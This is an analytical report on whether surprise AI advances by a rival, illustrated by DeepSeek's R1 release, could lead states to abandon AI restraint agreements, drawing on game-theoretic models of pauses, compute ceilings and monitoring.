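# Surprise Advances by a Rival and the Stability of AI Restraint Agreements

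## The DeepSeek episode and what an AI restraint agreement would be

In an artificial intelligence (AI) restraint agreement, states accept limits on developing more capable AI. They might pause development altogether, cap the size of the training runs that produce new models, or forbid certain kinds of research. As of early December 2026, no state is publicly party to a binding agreement of this kind, though researchers have drafted possible terms. Drafters have to account for the possibility that one party will later announce an AI system much better than the others thought it could build. The others may then doubt that their rival is complying, or that they can safely keep complying themselves.

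The best-known surprise advance by an AI rival came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that unsettled American investors and politicians. There was no AI restraint agreement at the time, so the episode offers only indirect evidence about how stable one would be. That episode, later Chinese releases and the record of older arms agreements make up most of the available evidence.

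### The releases of December 2024 and January 2025

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund, High-Flyer, used AI to make trading decisions. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an account from Stanford University, Liang had by then spent two years buying thousands of chips from the American chipmaker Nvidia. In December 2024 DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, a large language model (a system that learns from text to produce text). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. Mok rated V3 on par with GPT-4o and R1 on par with o1, both from the American developer OpenAI, at a small fraction of the price, though OpenAI's o1 Pro still gave better answers.

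The markets took a week to react. On Monday 27 January American technology shares fell steeply, and Nvidia lost 17 or 18 percent of its market value (published accounts differ), about $589 billion. Its shares rose by about 9 percent the next day, recovering roughly two fifths of the loss. According to Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a collection of reactions from the Council on Foreign Relations, investors reasoned that if a Chinese newcomer could come close to the Silicon Valley giants with mostly inferior chips, then Nvidia was overvalued, and perhaps the whole American AI industry was too.

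Observers called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that made Americans fear they were falling behind. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the comparison was wrong, at least for now. The Soviets had built Sputnik largely without American expertise or resources, whereas DeepSeek depended on American hardware. Sputnik was also a single achievement, while AI developers advance step by step and borrow from one another. Atalan allowed that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment.

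President Donald Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". He also called it "very much a positive development", because American companies might now get the same results for less money. Mok found the political response rather subdued compared with the stock market's. Investors were guessing at future demand for chips, so the $589 billion loss is a poor measure of how alarmed the American government was, and a worse measure of how alarmed it would have been if a treaty had been at stake.

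The first surprise was DeepSeek's performance. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached at the time. As Atalan described it, the conventional wisdom gave the United States a decisive advantage in such models, partly because American firms could afford enormous computing budgets. DeepSeek had not taken the lead, since it had only matched models that OpenAI already had, but it had shown that its lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current capability, was shorter than most Americans supposed.

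DeepSeek reported a training cost for V3 of $5.576 million, which is very little by industry standards. Analysts dispute how meaningful the figure is, because it covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, which unnamed experts told Reuters could have cost more than $1 billion.

It also mattered a good deal that the company was Chinese. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and many had expected this to hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the restrictions by slowing down a better one. The United States extended the restrictions to the H800 a year after first imposing them, but by then the chips were in China. Finally, DeepSeek let anyone download R1 for free and run it.

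Little of this was secret before the crash. The cost figure had been in a public report since December, and R1 had been available for a week. The kind of surprise advance that matters for agreements is a publicized result by a rival that is well beyond what the other side's leaders or public expected, whether or not it breaks a rule. By this definition, surprise depends as much on what people expected as on the system's abilities, and a rival can cause it without hiding anything.

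### Compute, algorithmic efficiency and open weights

Most proposals for restraint turn on three technical ideas, and DeepSeek's release happens to illustrate all of them.

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model and, by extension, the chips that do that work. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, or in chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days if every chip ran throughout. The company calculated the $5.576 million figure by multiplying those hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

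Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. DeepSeek's engineers seem to have improved it greatly, possibly because they were short of compute. Sebastian Elbaum, one of the fellows Froman consulted, singled out two of their methods. They programmed the chips at a very low level to get around limits on how fast data could move, a problem they would not have had with the latest Nvidia hardware. They also relied on reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, without human intervention, so that the model could improve itself.

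As a rough rule, a model's capability depends on the product *C* × *E*, where *C* is the compute spent on training and *E* is the efficiency of the algorithms. If a treaty caps *C* at 10^24 FLOP and *E* doubles every year (an illustrative rate), then after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. A party that found a better algorithm than anyone else's could therefore get well ahead of the others without breaking the treaty.

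An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds, so that anyone can run and test it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights. The company published R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence, and American companies, including Microsoft and the search company Perplexity, were soon offering DeepSeek's models on their own services. Outsiders could therefore check the claims about performance. They could not check the claims about cost in this way, because the weights do not show how many chips the company owned or how many failed experiments came before. Mok called the cost figure a unilateral assertion, though he knew of no substantive evidence against it. Similarly, a state in a restraint agreement could learn from an open release what its rival's model can do and still not know whether the rival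 had kept within the limits to build it.

### What the parties would give up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the fullest draft of a restraint agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to do it safely. That could take decades. In the meantime, the parties would limit the scale of training, restrict research and track the world's AI chips, but people could keep using existing AI.

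The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the news site Semafor, the group wants the United States and China to jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years so that the industry can put in place what safe development requires. The plan includes some far-fetched-sounding measures against cheating and still promises rapid economic growth. Semafor's reviewer liked the optimism but thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside.

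A pause is the simplest form of restraint to state: developers stop making models more capable than existing ones, for a fixed period or until some condition holds. It is less simple than it sounds, because someone must still decide what counts as more capable and what research leads to more capable models. But if a party presents a new frontier model that it trained after the pause began, the others can suspect a breach without subtle measurements.

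A compute ceiling limits how much computation may be used to train one model. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. To make the ceiling enforceable, the parties would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was far over that limit, so it would have had to be in a monitored facility.

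The ceiling is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what they would allow, and that training gpt-oss-120B, an American open-weight model, took about 5 × 10^24. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and that a ceiling set too high would do more harm than one set too low. The parties could move the ceiling later, but they might not agree on whether to raise or lower it just after one of them had surprised the other.

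Scher and colleagues accept that AI could keep improving under a compute ceiling through better algorithms and software, so they would have the parties prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, as well as research that would undermine efforts to verify the agreement. DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of each chip look like work that this prohibition would have to cover. The prohibition would be much harder to police than a compute ceiling, because a data centre fills a building and draws power, while a better algorithm may begin as one researcher's idea. To police research, the draft agreement relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other things.

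All of these forms require the leader to give up something that the followers do not. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal, but they argue that a lone pause would achieve little anyway. They estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and they admit that they do not know how far the present frontier is from superintelligence. Still, the guesses explain why a surprise could do so much damage. An American president who signed would be giving up a lead of some months in exchange for safety, and a release like R1 would suggest that the lead had been smaller than claimed or was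 already gone.

### Where matters stood in early December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has promised to develop it more slowly. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, which is broader than MIRI's use of the word. One aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, is to set up a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

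Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. That would limit how armies use AI but not how capable developers can make it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the meeting.

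The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The summit is very unlikely to produce a restraint agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* that the American hosts planned to press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. At Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

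Britain, which takes over the group's presidency for 2027, has larger ambitions. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out the plan for a "Manchester Compact", under which AI developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. These measures would be useful in an agreement, but they don't include a pause or a ceiling. Britain will probably make no substantive move in Miami and will begin with private talks, according to Politico reporting cited in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

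The effect of a surprise on a restraint agreement is hypothetical for now. Suppose the United States and China had signed one in 2024 and DeepSeek had still released R1 in January 2025. The model would have clearly violated the MIRI ceiling, if the estimate of its compute is right, but a ceiling ten times higher would have allowed it. News coverage might have been much the same whether or not the release broke the agreement.

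Americans would also have disagreed about what had happened. Rush Doshi, another of Froman's fellows, described two schools of thought in the week of the crash. One held that DeepSeek had relied on advanced chips it could not admit to having, and the other that its engineers had found ways to manage with few. Had a compute ceiling been in force, the first school would have been accusing China of cheating, and the second would have been saying that the ceiling did not work. There would also have been disagreement about the Chinese government's role. Atalan thought it had probably orchestrated the timing of R1 and three other Chinese releases that month, while Mok doubted that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise at all. No restraint agreement existed for DeepSeek to break, so the episode leaves open what the same event would do to one.

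## How a rival's surprise could make a state leave

A government that hears of a rival's unexpected AI advance has to work out what happened before it can decide how to respond. If a restraint agreement is in force, the government has to ask whether its rival has broken the limits and, if not, whether the limits are still worth keeping.

### What a surprise might mean

The rival may have cheated, either by training a model above the ceiling or by using a data centre that it never declared. A state with one secret data centre may have others, and these might be a bigger problem than the model it has revealed.

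The rival may also have made its progress within the rules, for instance by finding a better algorithm while staying under a compute ceiling. More inspections would not help, because inspectors would correctly report no violation. The other state's complaint is about the terms of the agreement, and only changing those terms would settle it.

The advance may have come from an outsider, such as a company in a country that never signed. Both parties then fall behind the outsider. Either could leave the agreement to catch up, but that would also restart the race with its original rival. Establishing who made the advance may take some time, particularly if the outsider started from weights that one of the parties had published.

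Finally, the other side may have read too much into the result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes an example from the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately put the Soviets far ahead, with hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States began a rapid and expensive build-up. When the Americans learned of their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

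More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A rival might run slightly over the ceiling, find a better algorithm and exaggerate the result.

### Why a state would leave

A state might leave because it suspects cheating. It might also leave because its position relative to the rival has weakened, even if it is confident that nobody cheated. Or its leaders might give in to voters, legislators and companies at home who demand withdrawal, whatever the leaders believe.

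A clean inspection can remove a suspicion, but it doesn't help a state whose rival has overtaken it without cheating. Neither a clean inspection nor a strong position will help a president whose legislature has already made up its mind. Overestimating a rival's result is dangerous mainly because of domestic politics. The mistake gives a state no lasting reason to leave, but it can do a good deal of political damage before anybody corrects it.

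A state that leaves an agreement openly will usually have to give notice first, while one that defects in secret gives none and hopes to gain a head start. Fear that a rival will defect in secret is a large part of what might drive a state to withdraw openly.

### How much suspicion a surprise justifies

Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a state's suspicion that a rival is cheating. The new odds of cheating equal the old odds times the probability of the evidence if the rival is cheating, divided by its probability if the rival is complying. The numbers below are invented because nobody has data on cheating in AI agreements.

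Suppose a government begins by thinking there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating, which is odds of 1 to 19. It reckons that a cheating rival would produce a surprise of this size 40 percent of the time and an honest one 10 percent of the time. The surprise is four times as likely from a cheat, so the odds become 4 to 19. Written out in full:

P(cheating | surprise) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 17%

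The suspicion has more than tripled, yet the odds are still nearly five to one that the rival is honest.

Suppose inspectors then visit and find nothing. A competent cheat might hide the evidence, so assume they would find nothing 30 percent of the time if the rival were cheating and 95 percent of the time if it were not. Their finding lowers the estimated probability of cheating to about 6 percent, almost where it began. If they had reported a problem instead, the probability would have risen to about 75 percent, leaving a one in four chance of a false alarm.

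How much a surprise should raise suspicion depends heavily on how often an honest rival surprises people. If the true figure is 30 percent rather than 10, the surprise should raise suspicion only from 5 percent to 7. Many Americans in early 2025 would probably have guessed too low, since they had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back. A government that thinks honest surprises are nearly impossible will treat every surprise as proof of cheating. The initial level of suspicion matters too. If a government starts at 20 percent, the surprise raises its suspicion to 50, and the clean inspection lowers it only to 24.

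A classic result in economics shows why even a government with good statisticians could abandon an agreement over an innocent surprise. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose firms promise to hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but it also falls if customers happen to want less. So the firms agree on a trigger price and hold back as long as the market price stays above it. When the price drops below the trigger, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then return to restraint.

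Every firm is tempted to produce a little extra, but extra output makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger, which would lead to a period of poor profits for every firm, including the one that overproduced. If the firms have set the trigger correctly, the expected loss just cancels the gain and no firm cheats. Demand still dips now and then, and when it does, the cartel breaks down even though no firm has cheated.

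Firms respond to a low price by competing, even though every firm can work out that nobody cheated. If they forgave a low price whenever they believed nobody had cheated, overproducing would go unpunished and firms would start doing it. In one of Green and Porter's numerical examples, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of triggering a breakdown in any normal week, and each breakdown lasts ten weeks, so the cartel fails about once a year. Porter estimated roughly these figures for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

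The argument partly carries over to AI if a rival's announced models take the place of the market price. Two states that could not see into each other's laboratories might keep to their limits as long as neither announced a model far beyond expectations. Their agreement would sometimes collapse over a discovery made without cheating, and they could not excuse such discoveries without weakening the deterrent. But a price war ends on schedule and leaves the firms much as they were, whereas a state would keep what it learned in six months of racing. Green and Porter also assume that the firms have no accurate figures for each other's output. States can send inspectors, so they need not rely on such a crude trigger.

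Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have a simple model that helps show how much suspicion it should take before a state leaves. They built it, though, to assess agreements that special hardware in AI chips would help to police. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. For illustration, they set the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides at 10 percent. If the first state to defect has a chance *P* of going on to win, its expected value from defecting is 1.5 × 0.9 × *P*. Cooperation is stable when this is less than 1, that is, when *P* is below 0.74.

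That calculation assumes that the rival will cooperate, which a surprise calls into question. Suppose *P* is 0.7. The first state to defect can then expect 0.945 and the second only 0.405. A state that sees even a 10 percent chance that its rival is about to defect does slightly better by going first, since cooperating is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.405, or about 0.94. A 17 percent chance would be more than enough, and the rival can make the same calculation and become nervous too. But if each side can detect the other's defection so fast that going first gives no advantage, *P* is 0.5 and both can expect 0.675 from a race. Each state then does better by staying in the agreement, however suspicious it is. Whether a given level of suspicion breaks the agreement therefore depends on how much a head start is worth.

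Aarne and Petrie point out that their game treats defection as all or nothing. In practice a state might refuse one inspection, or do some quiet research into getting round the hardware, without building a secret data centre. They think an agreement could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted more intrusive inspections for a while. A state that was wrongly suspected could also offer to accept such inspections, and should lose less by doing so.

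### A weaker position without any cheating

A state might fully trust that its rival has complied so far and still leave the agreement, because it could no longer respond in time if the rival cheated later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the most detailed treatment of this problem, considers a leader and a follower that have both paused research into more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own research before the follower overtakes it. The time it has to do this is the response window.

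Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

- Both keep the pause, and each gets *C* = 2.5.
- One breaks out unanswered, and gets *T* = 3.2.
- Both race, and each gets *R* = 1.0.
- One waits while the other advances, and the one that waits gets *S* = 0.6.

Gan builds these numbers from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control over the outcome is worth 4, which the two countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Under mutual restraint, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0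 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change this. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret advance, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat whom the rival catches in time gets *R*, because the rival restarts and they race. A cheat who escapes gets *T*. For honesty to pay at least as well as this gamble, monitoring has to satisfy

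*m* ≥ ξ / *w*, where ξ = ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

This is the deterrence bound. A shorter window demands more monitoring. But monitoring costs money, 27 units for each unit of *m* in Gan's example, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains by cooperating. That sets the participation bound:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / 27 = 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

The two bounds meet when *w* is 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the response window is any shorter, the monitoring that would deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties.

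What remains is to find the response window itself. The follower makes progress partly through its own research, at a speed *a*, and partly through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and the follower does not, the gap shrinks at a rate of *a* + δ*G* and reaches zero after

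*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G* / *a*

This *T*\* is the catch-up time and is unrelated to the payoff *T*. It is longer than the leader's lead because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, and near the end it has to rely on its own research. Gan uses figures from the AI Futures Project, which suggested a lead of about six months and a catch-up time of about twelve. The leader's window to respond to a secret advance is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

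At the beginning of the pause, the window is 12 months and the agreement passes easily, but it later stops passing even if nobody cheats and the visible gap stays the same. The pause stops research but not data-centre construction, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only once a year because research has diminishing returns. Even so, a secret programme that begins late in the pause starts with far more capacity than one that begins early, so the follower can close the same gap faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year of perfect compliance and 5.7 after two. It falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is the last date at which both countries would accept the agreement and keep to it.

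The date is sensitive to the inputs. The agreement lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if the leader needs two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. Gan describes the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A as running from 2035 to 2040, much longer than the couple of years that Semafor reported. A five-year pause would need considerably better terms than the baseline example has.

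### What a shock like DeepSeek's would do

Gan does not model a surprise, but one is easy to add to the formula for catch-up time. The formula assumes the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, so the calculations here leave out compute growth. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply that *u* is about 3.92 and δ about 0.133.

Suppose the leader discovers that the capability gap is only half what it had believed. Then *u* falls to 1.96, and catch-up time falls to ln(2.96) / 0.133, or about 8.2 months. If the leader was right about the gap but the follower's own research is twice as fast as the leader had believed, *u* also halves and catch-up time is again about 8.2 months. This second case is closer to what DeepSeek's engineering suggested. Doubling the rate of diffusion, because the follower copies much better than anyone had realised, gives nearly the same figure.

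A catch-up time of 8.2 months is longer than the critical 6.89, so the agreement survives if the leader can restart at once. Each month of delay adds a month to the critical time, so the agreement narrowly survives a one-month delay (7.89 months) but fails with a two-month delay (8.89 months). Two months does not seem long for a government to confirm a report, reach a decision and get thousands of researchers and chips back to work. If the gap turns out to be half as wide and the follower's research twice as fast, catch-up time drops to 5.1 months, which is too short even for an instant response.

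Even an agreement that passes the test cannot continue unchanged. The parties would have set their monitoring for a 12-month window, at 0.032 findings per month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time. Over 8.2 months, the same monitoring gives only a 23 percent chance. The follower's expected payoff from breaking out rises to about 2.7, against 2.5 for cooperating, so it now has a reason to cheat. Raising the monitoring rate by nearly half would restore deterrence and still leave both countries better off than in a race. But they would have to agree to the increase just after the surprise, when the leader is least inclined to wait and the follower is perhaps least inclined to let in more inspectors.

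In a strict pause, a follower that complies makes no progress, so a shock of this kind can only come from correcting a mistaken estimate or from efficiency research that the rules failed to stop. An agreement that caps compute is more exposed, because better algorithms can narrow the gap month after month while everybody complies.

Gan runs a related experiment with the fuller version of the model, in which research accelerates. The follower stays six months behind but relies more on its own research and less on diffusion. The table shows the results with no restart delay.

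| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last date the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 | never |

In the second row, the follower's own research is about twice as fast as in the baseline, as in the DeepSeek-like shock. Gan slows diffusion to keep the follower's initial speed unchanged, and catch-up time at the start is still over nine months. But the agreement ends at month 8.0, less than half as long as before. Growing compute speeds up a country's own research but not diffusion, so a follower that relies more on its own research gains more from each month of the pause. In a real surprise, diffusion would not slow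 to compensate, so the agreement would presumably end even sooner.

Deterrence is harder between equal rivals. If overtaking were enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring could deter either of them, since any secret progress would put one ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

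A rival's surprise might also make the agreement easier to sustain, if it lowered the share of control the leader expects from a race without also shortening the window. Gan's baseline gives each country an equal share if they race. If the leader expects 55 percent, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8, because the follower has less to gain from keeping it. If the leader expects 45 percent, it lasts until month 25.7. Gan treats the two effects separately and does not say which would be larger. I would find it hard to estimate either one from my reading of the DeepSeek episode.

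### How far to trust the model

Gan makes plain that the payoffs are invented, and no evidence guides the values for survival and control. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Growing compute shortens the window while the visible gap stays the same, and this result does not depend on the particular numbers.

Some of the model's assumptions make the agreement look more stable than it would be in practice. Monitoring in the model never produces a false alarm, so no country restarts because of one. In the Bayesian example above, a quarter of the alarms that followed a surprise would have been false, and each could have set off a race that nobody wanted. The model's deterrence also might not reassure a defence ministry, because at the minimum level of monitoring a secret advance would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cheating stays unattractive only because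 the cheat stands to lose so much in the other 32 percent of cases.

Another assumption may make the agreement look more fragile than it is. Gan counts the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen frontier. But in the model's simulation, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, because it has more compute and restarts faster. Being overtaken is a disaster only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack or coerce the other.

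The payoffs also make governments rather slow to leave. If open withdrawal leads to a race in any case, a state that suspects its rival should leave only when the chance of cheating exceeds (*C* − *R*) / (*C* − *S*), which is 1.5 / 1.9, or 79 percent. A suspicion of 17 percent is far too low. The threshold is this high because *S* is set at 0.6, which makes being left behind only a little worse than racing. If a government thought being left behind was as bad as −10, the threshold would drop to 12 percent, and a suspicion of 17 percent would be enough to make it leave.

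Perhaps the most important limitation is that mutual racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is. Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is keeping the pause or racing. A surprise might therefore break an agreement just by changing what each side expects of the other, even if the payoffs and windows stay the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result for two competing firms that share the danger when their AI outruns safety progress. Depending on the risk of disaster, the speed of safety progress and the payoffs, the only equilibrium may be racing, the only equilibrium may be restraint, or both may be equilibria. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them.

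### Whether it helps to know a rival's capability

Gan takes the danger of a race as given, at 40 percent in the example. Other economists and political scientists have asked what makes a race more or less dangerous, including whether competitors are safer when they know how capable their rivals are. That question matters here because a surprise is partly new knowledge about a rival.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave the first formal answer in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where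 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the teams cut corners whenever they are close in capability, which happens more often.

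More information does not increase the risk at every setting. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the same formulas give a 78 percent chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, though their abstract says without qualification that information increases the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model by adding luck, so the better-scoring team is more likely to win but no longer certain to. A number they call decisiveness sets how much more likely. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 65 percent by giving up a tenth of the safety scale. At a decisiveness of 1, the same sacrifice would add only 2 or 3 percentage points, which is hardly worth a greater risk of disaster.

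When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities has two effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, since the laggard has little hope and the leader has little need to hurry. Rivals who learn that they are close together cut safety drastically. This second effect is larger when decisiveness is high, which makes it safer to keep capabilities private. Below a threshold, which is 6 for the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the first effect is larger and public knowledge is safer.

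Four historical cases illustrate the theory, each with a different combination of secrecy and distance. Sputnik publicly showed the Americans that the Soviets were close to them or ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match it. Four cases chosen as illustrations cannot really test the theory, and the space race was not obviously dangerous in the model's sense. But the logic fits January 2025 fairly well, when DeepSeek's public release showed Americans that a rival they had thought distant was close.

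Other work supports the same conclusion about small gaps. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard holds back from using such a technology until it catches up with the leader, at least if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what its opponent does. The experiment's findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial game, so they are suggestive at best.

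These models describe the race that would follow if a state left an agreement, which affects the decision to leave, but none of them includes the agreement itself. Suppose a surprise shows two rivals that they are closer than they had thought, and they conclude that a race would carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe rather than the 40 percent in Gan's example. The payoff from racing falls from 1.0 to 0.7, so cooperation is worth more by comparison. Both countries will pay more for monitoring, and the critical window shrinks from 6.89 months to about 4.9. The 8.2-month window that was too short for a leader with a two-month delay would now be long enough.

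This has a limit, because the agreement depends on the threat to restart. Once the chance of catastrophe in a race passes about 53 percent, the leader would do better to let a cheating follower go ahead than to race it, and the follower knows this. Gan finds the same problem with the AI Futures Project's much grimmer figures, which include an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. Under those figures, the threat is not believable until the countries have done about six months of safety research during the pause, and by month 10.4 the window has become too short. The agreement would have to survive its first six months without a credible deterrent, so it would be most vulnerable to a surprise in that period.

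## What DeepSeek and later Chinese releases changed

No treaty was at stake in January 2025, but R1 could still have changed American policy, and the timing of later events gives some idea of whether it did. Washington and the AI companies were busy over the next six months, but most of that activity did not originate with DeepSeek.

### January to July 2025

The table sorts the main acts by their apparent relation to DeepSeek. An act was "under way" if officials or a company had committed to its substance before Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January. It was "speeded up" if people already wanted it and DeepSeek may have given them an occasion or an argument for it. It was "plausibly caused" by DeepSeek if it is hard to imagine otherwise. These labels are judgments, and "speeded up" is the most open to dispute.

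| Date in 2025 | Act | Relation to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI | Under way |
| 21 January | OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | Under way |
| 23 January | Trump orders his staff to write an AI action plan within 180 days | Under way |
| 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley introduces a bill to cut American AI ties with China | Speeded up |
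| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, a reasoning model | Under way |
| 6 February | OpenAI starts showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Plausibly caused |
| 7 February | House members introduce the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Plausibly caused |
| 11 February | The United States declines to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit | Under way |
| 31 March | OpenAI says it will release an open-weight model | Speeded up |
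| 9 April | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Perhaps speeded up |
| 13 May | The Commerce Department drops a Biden rule that limited chip exports to most of the world | No clear link |
| 14 July | Nvidia says the government will let it sell H20s to China again | No clear link |
| 23 July | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan | Under way |

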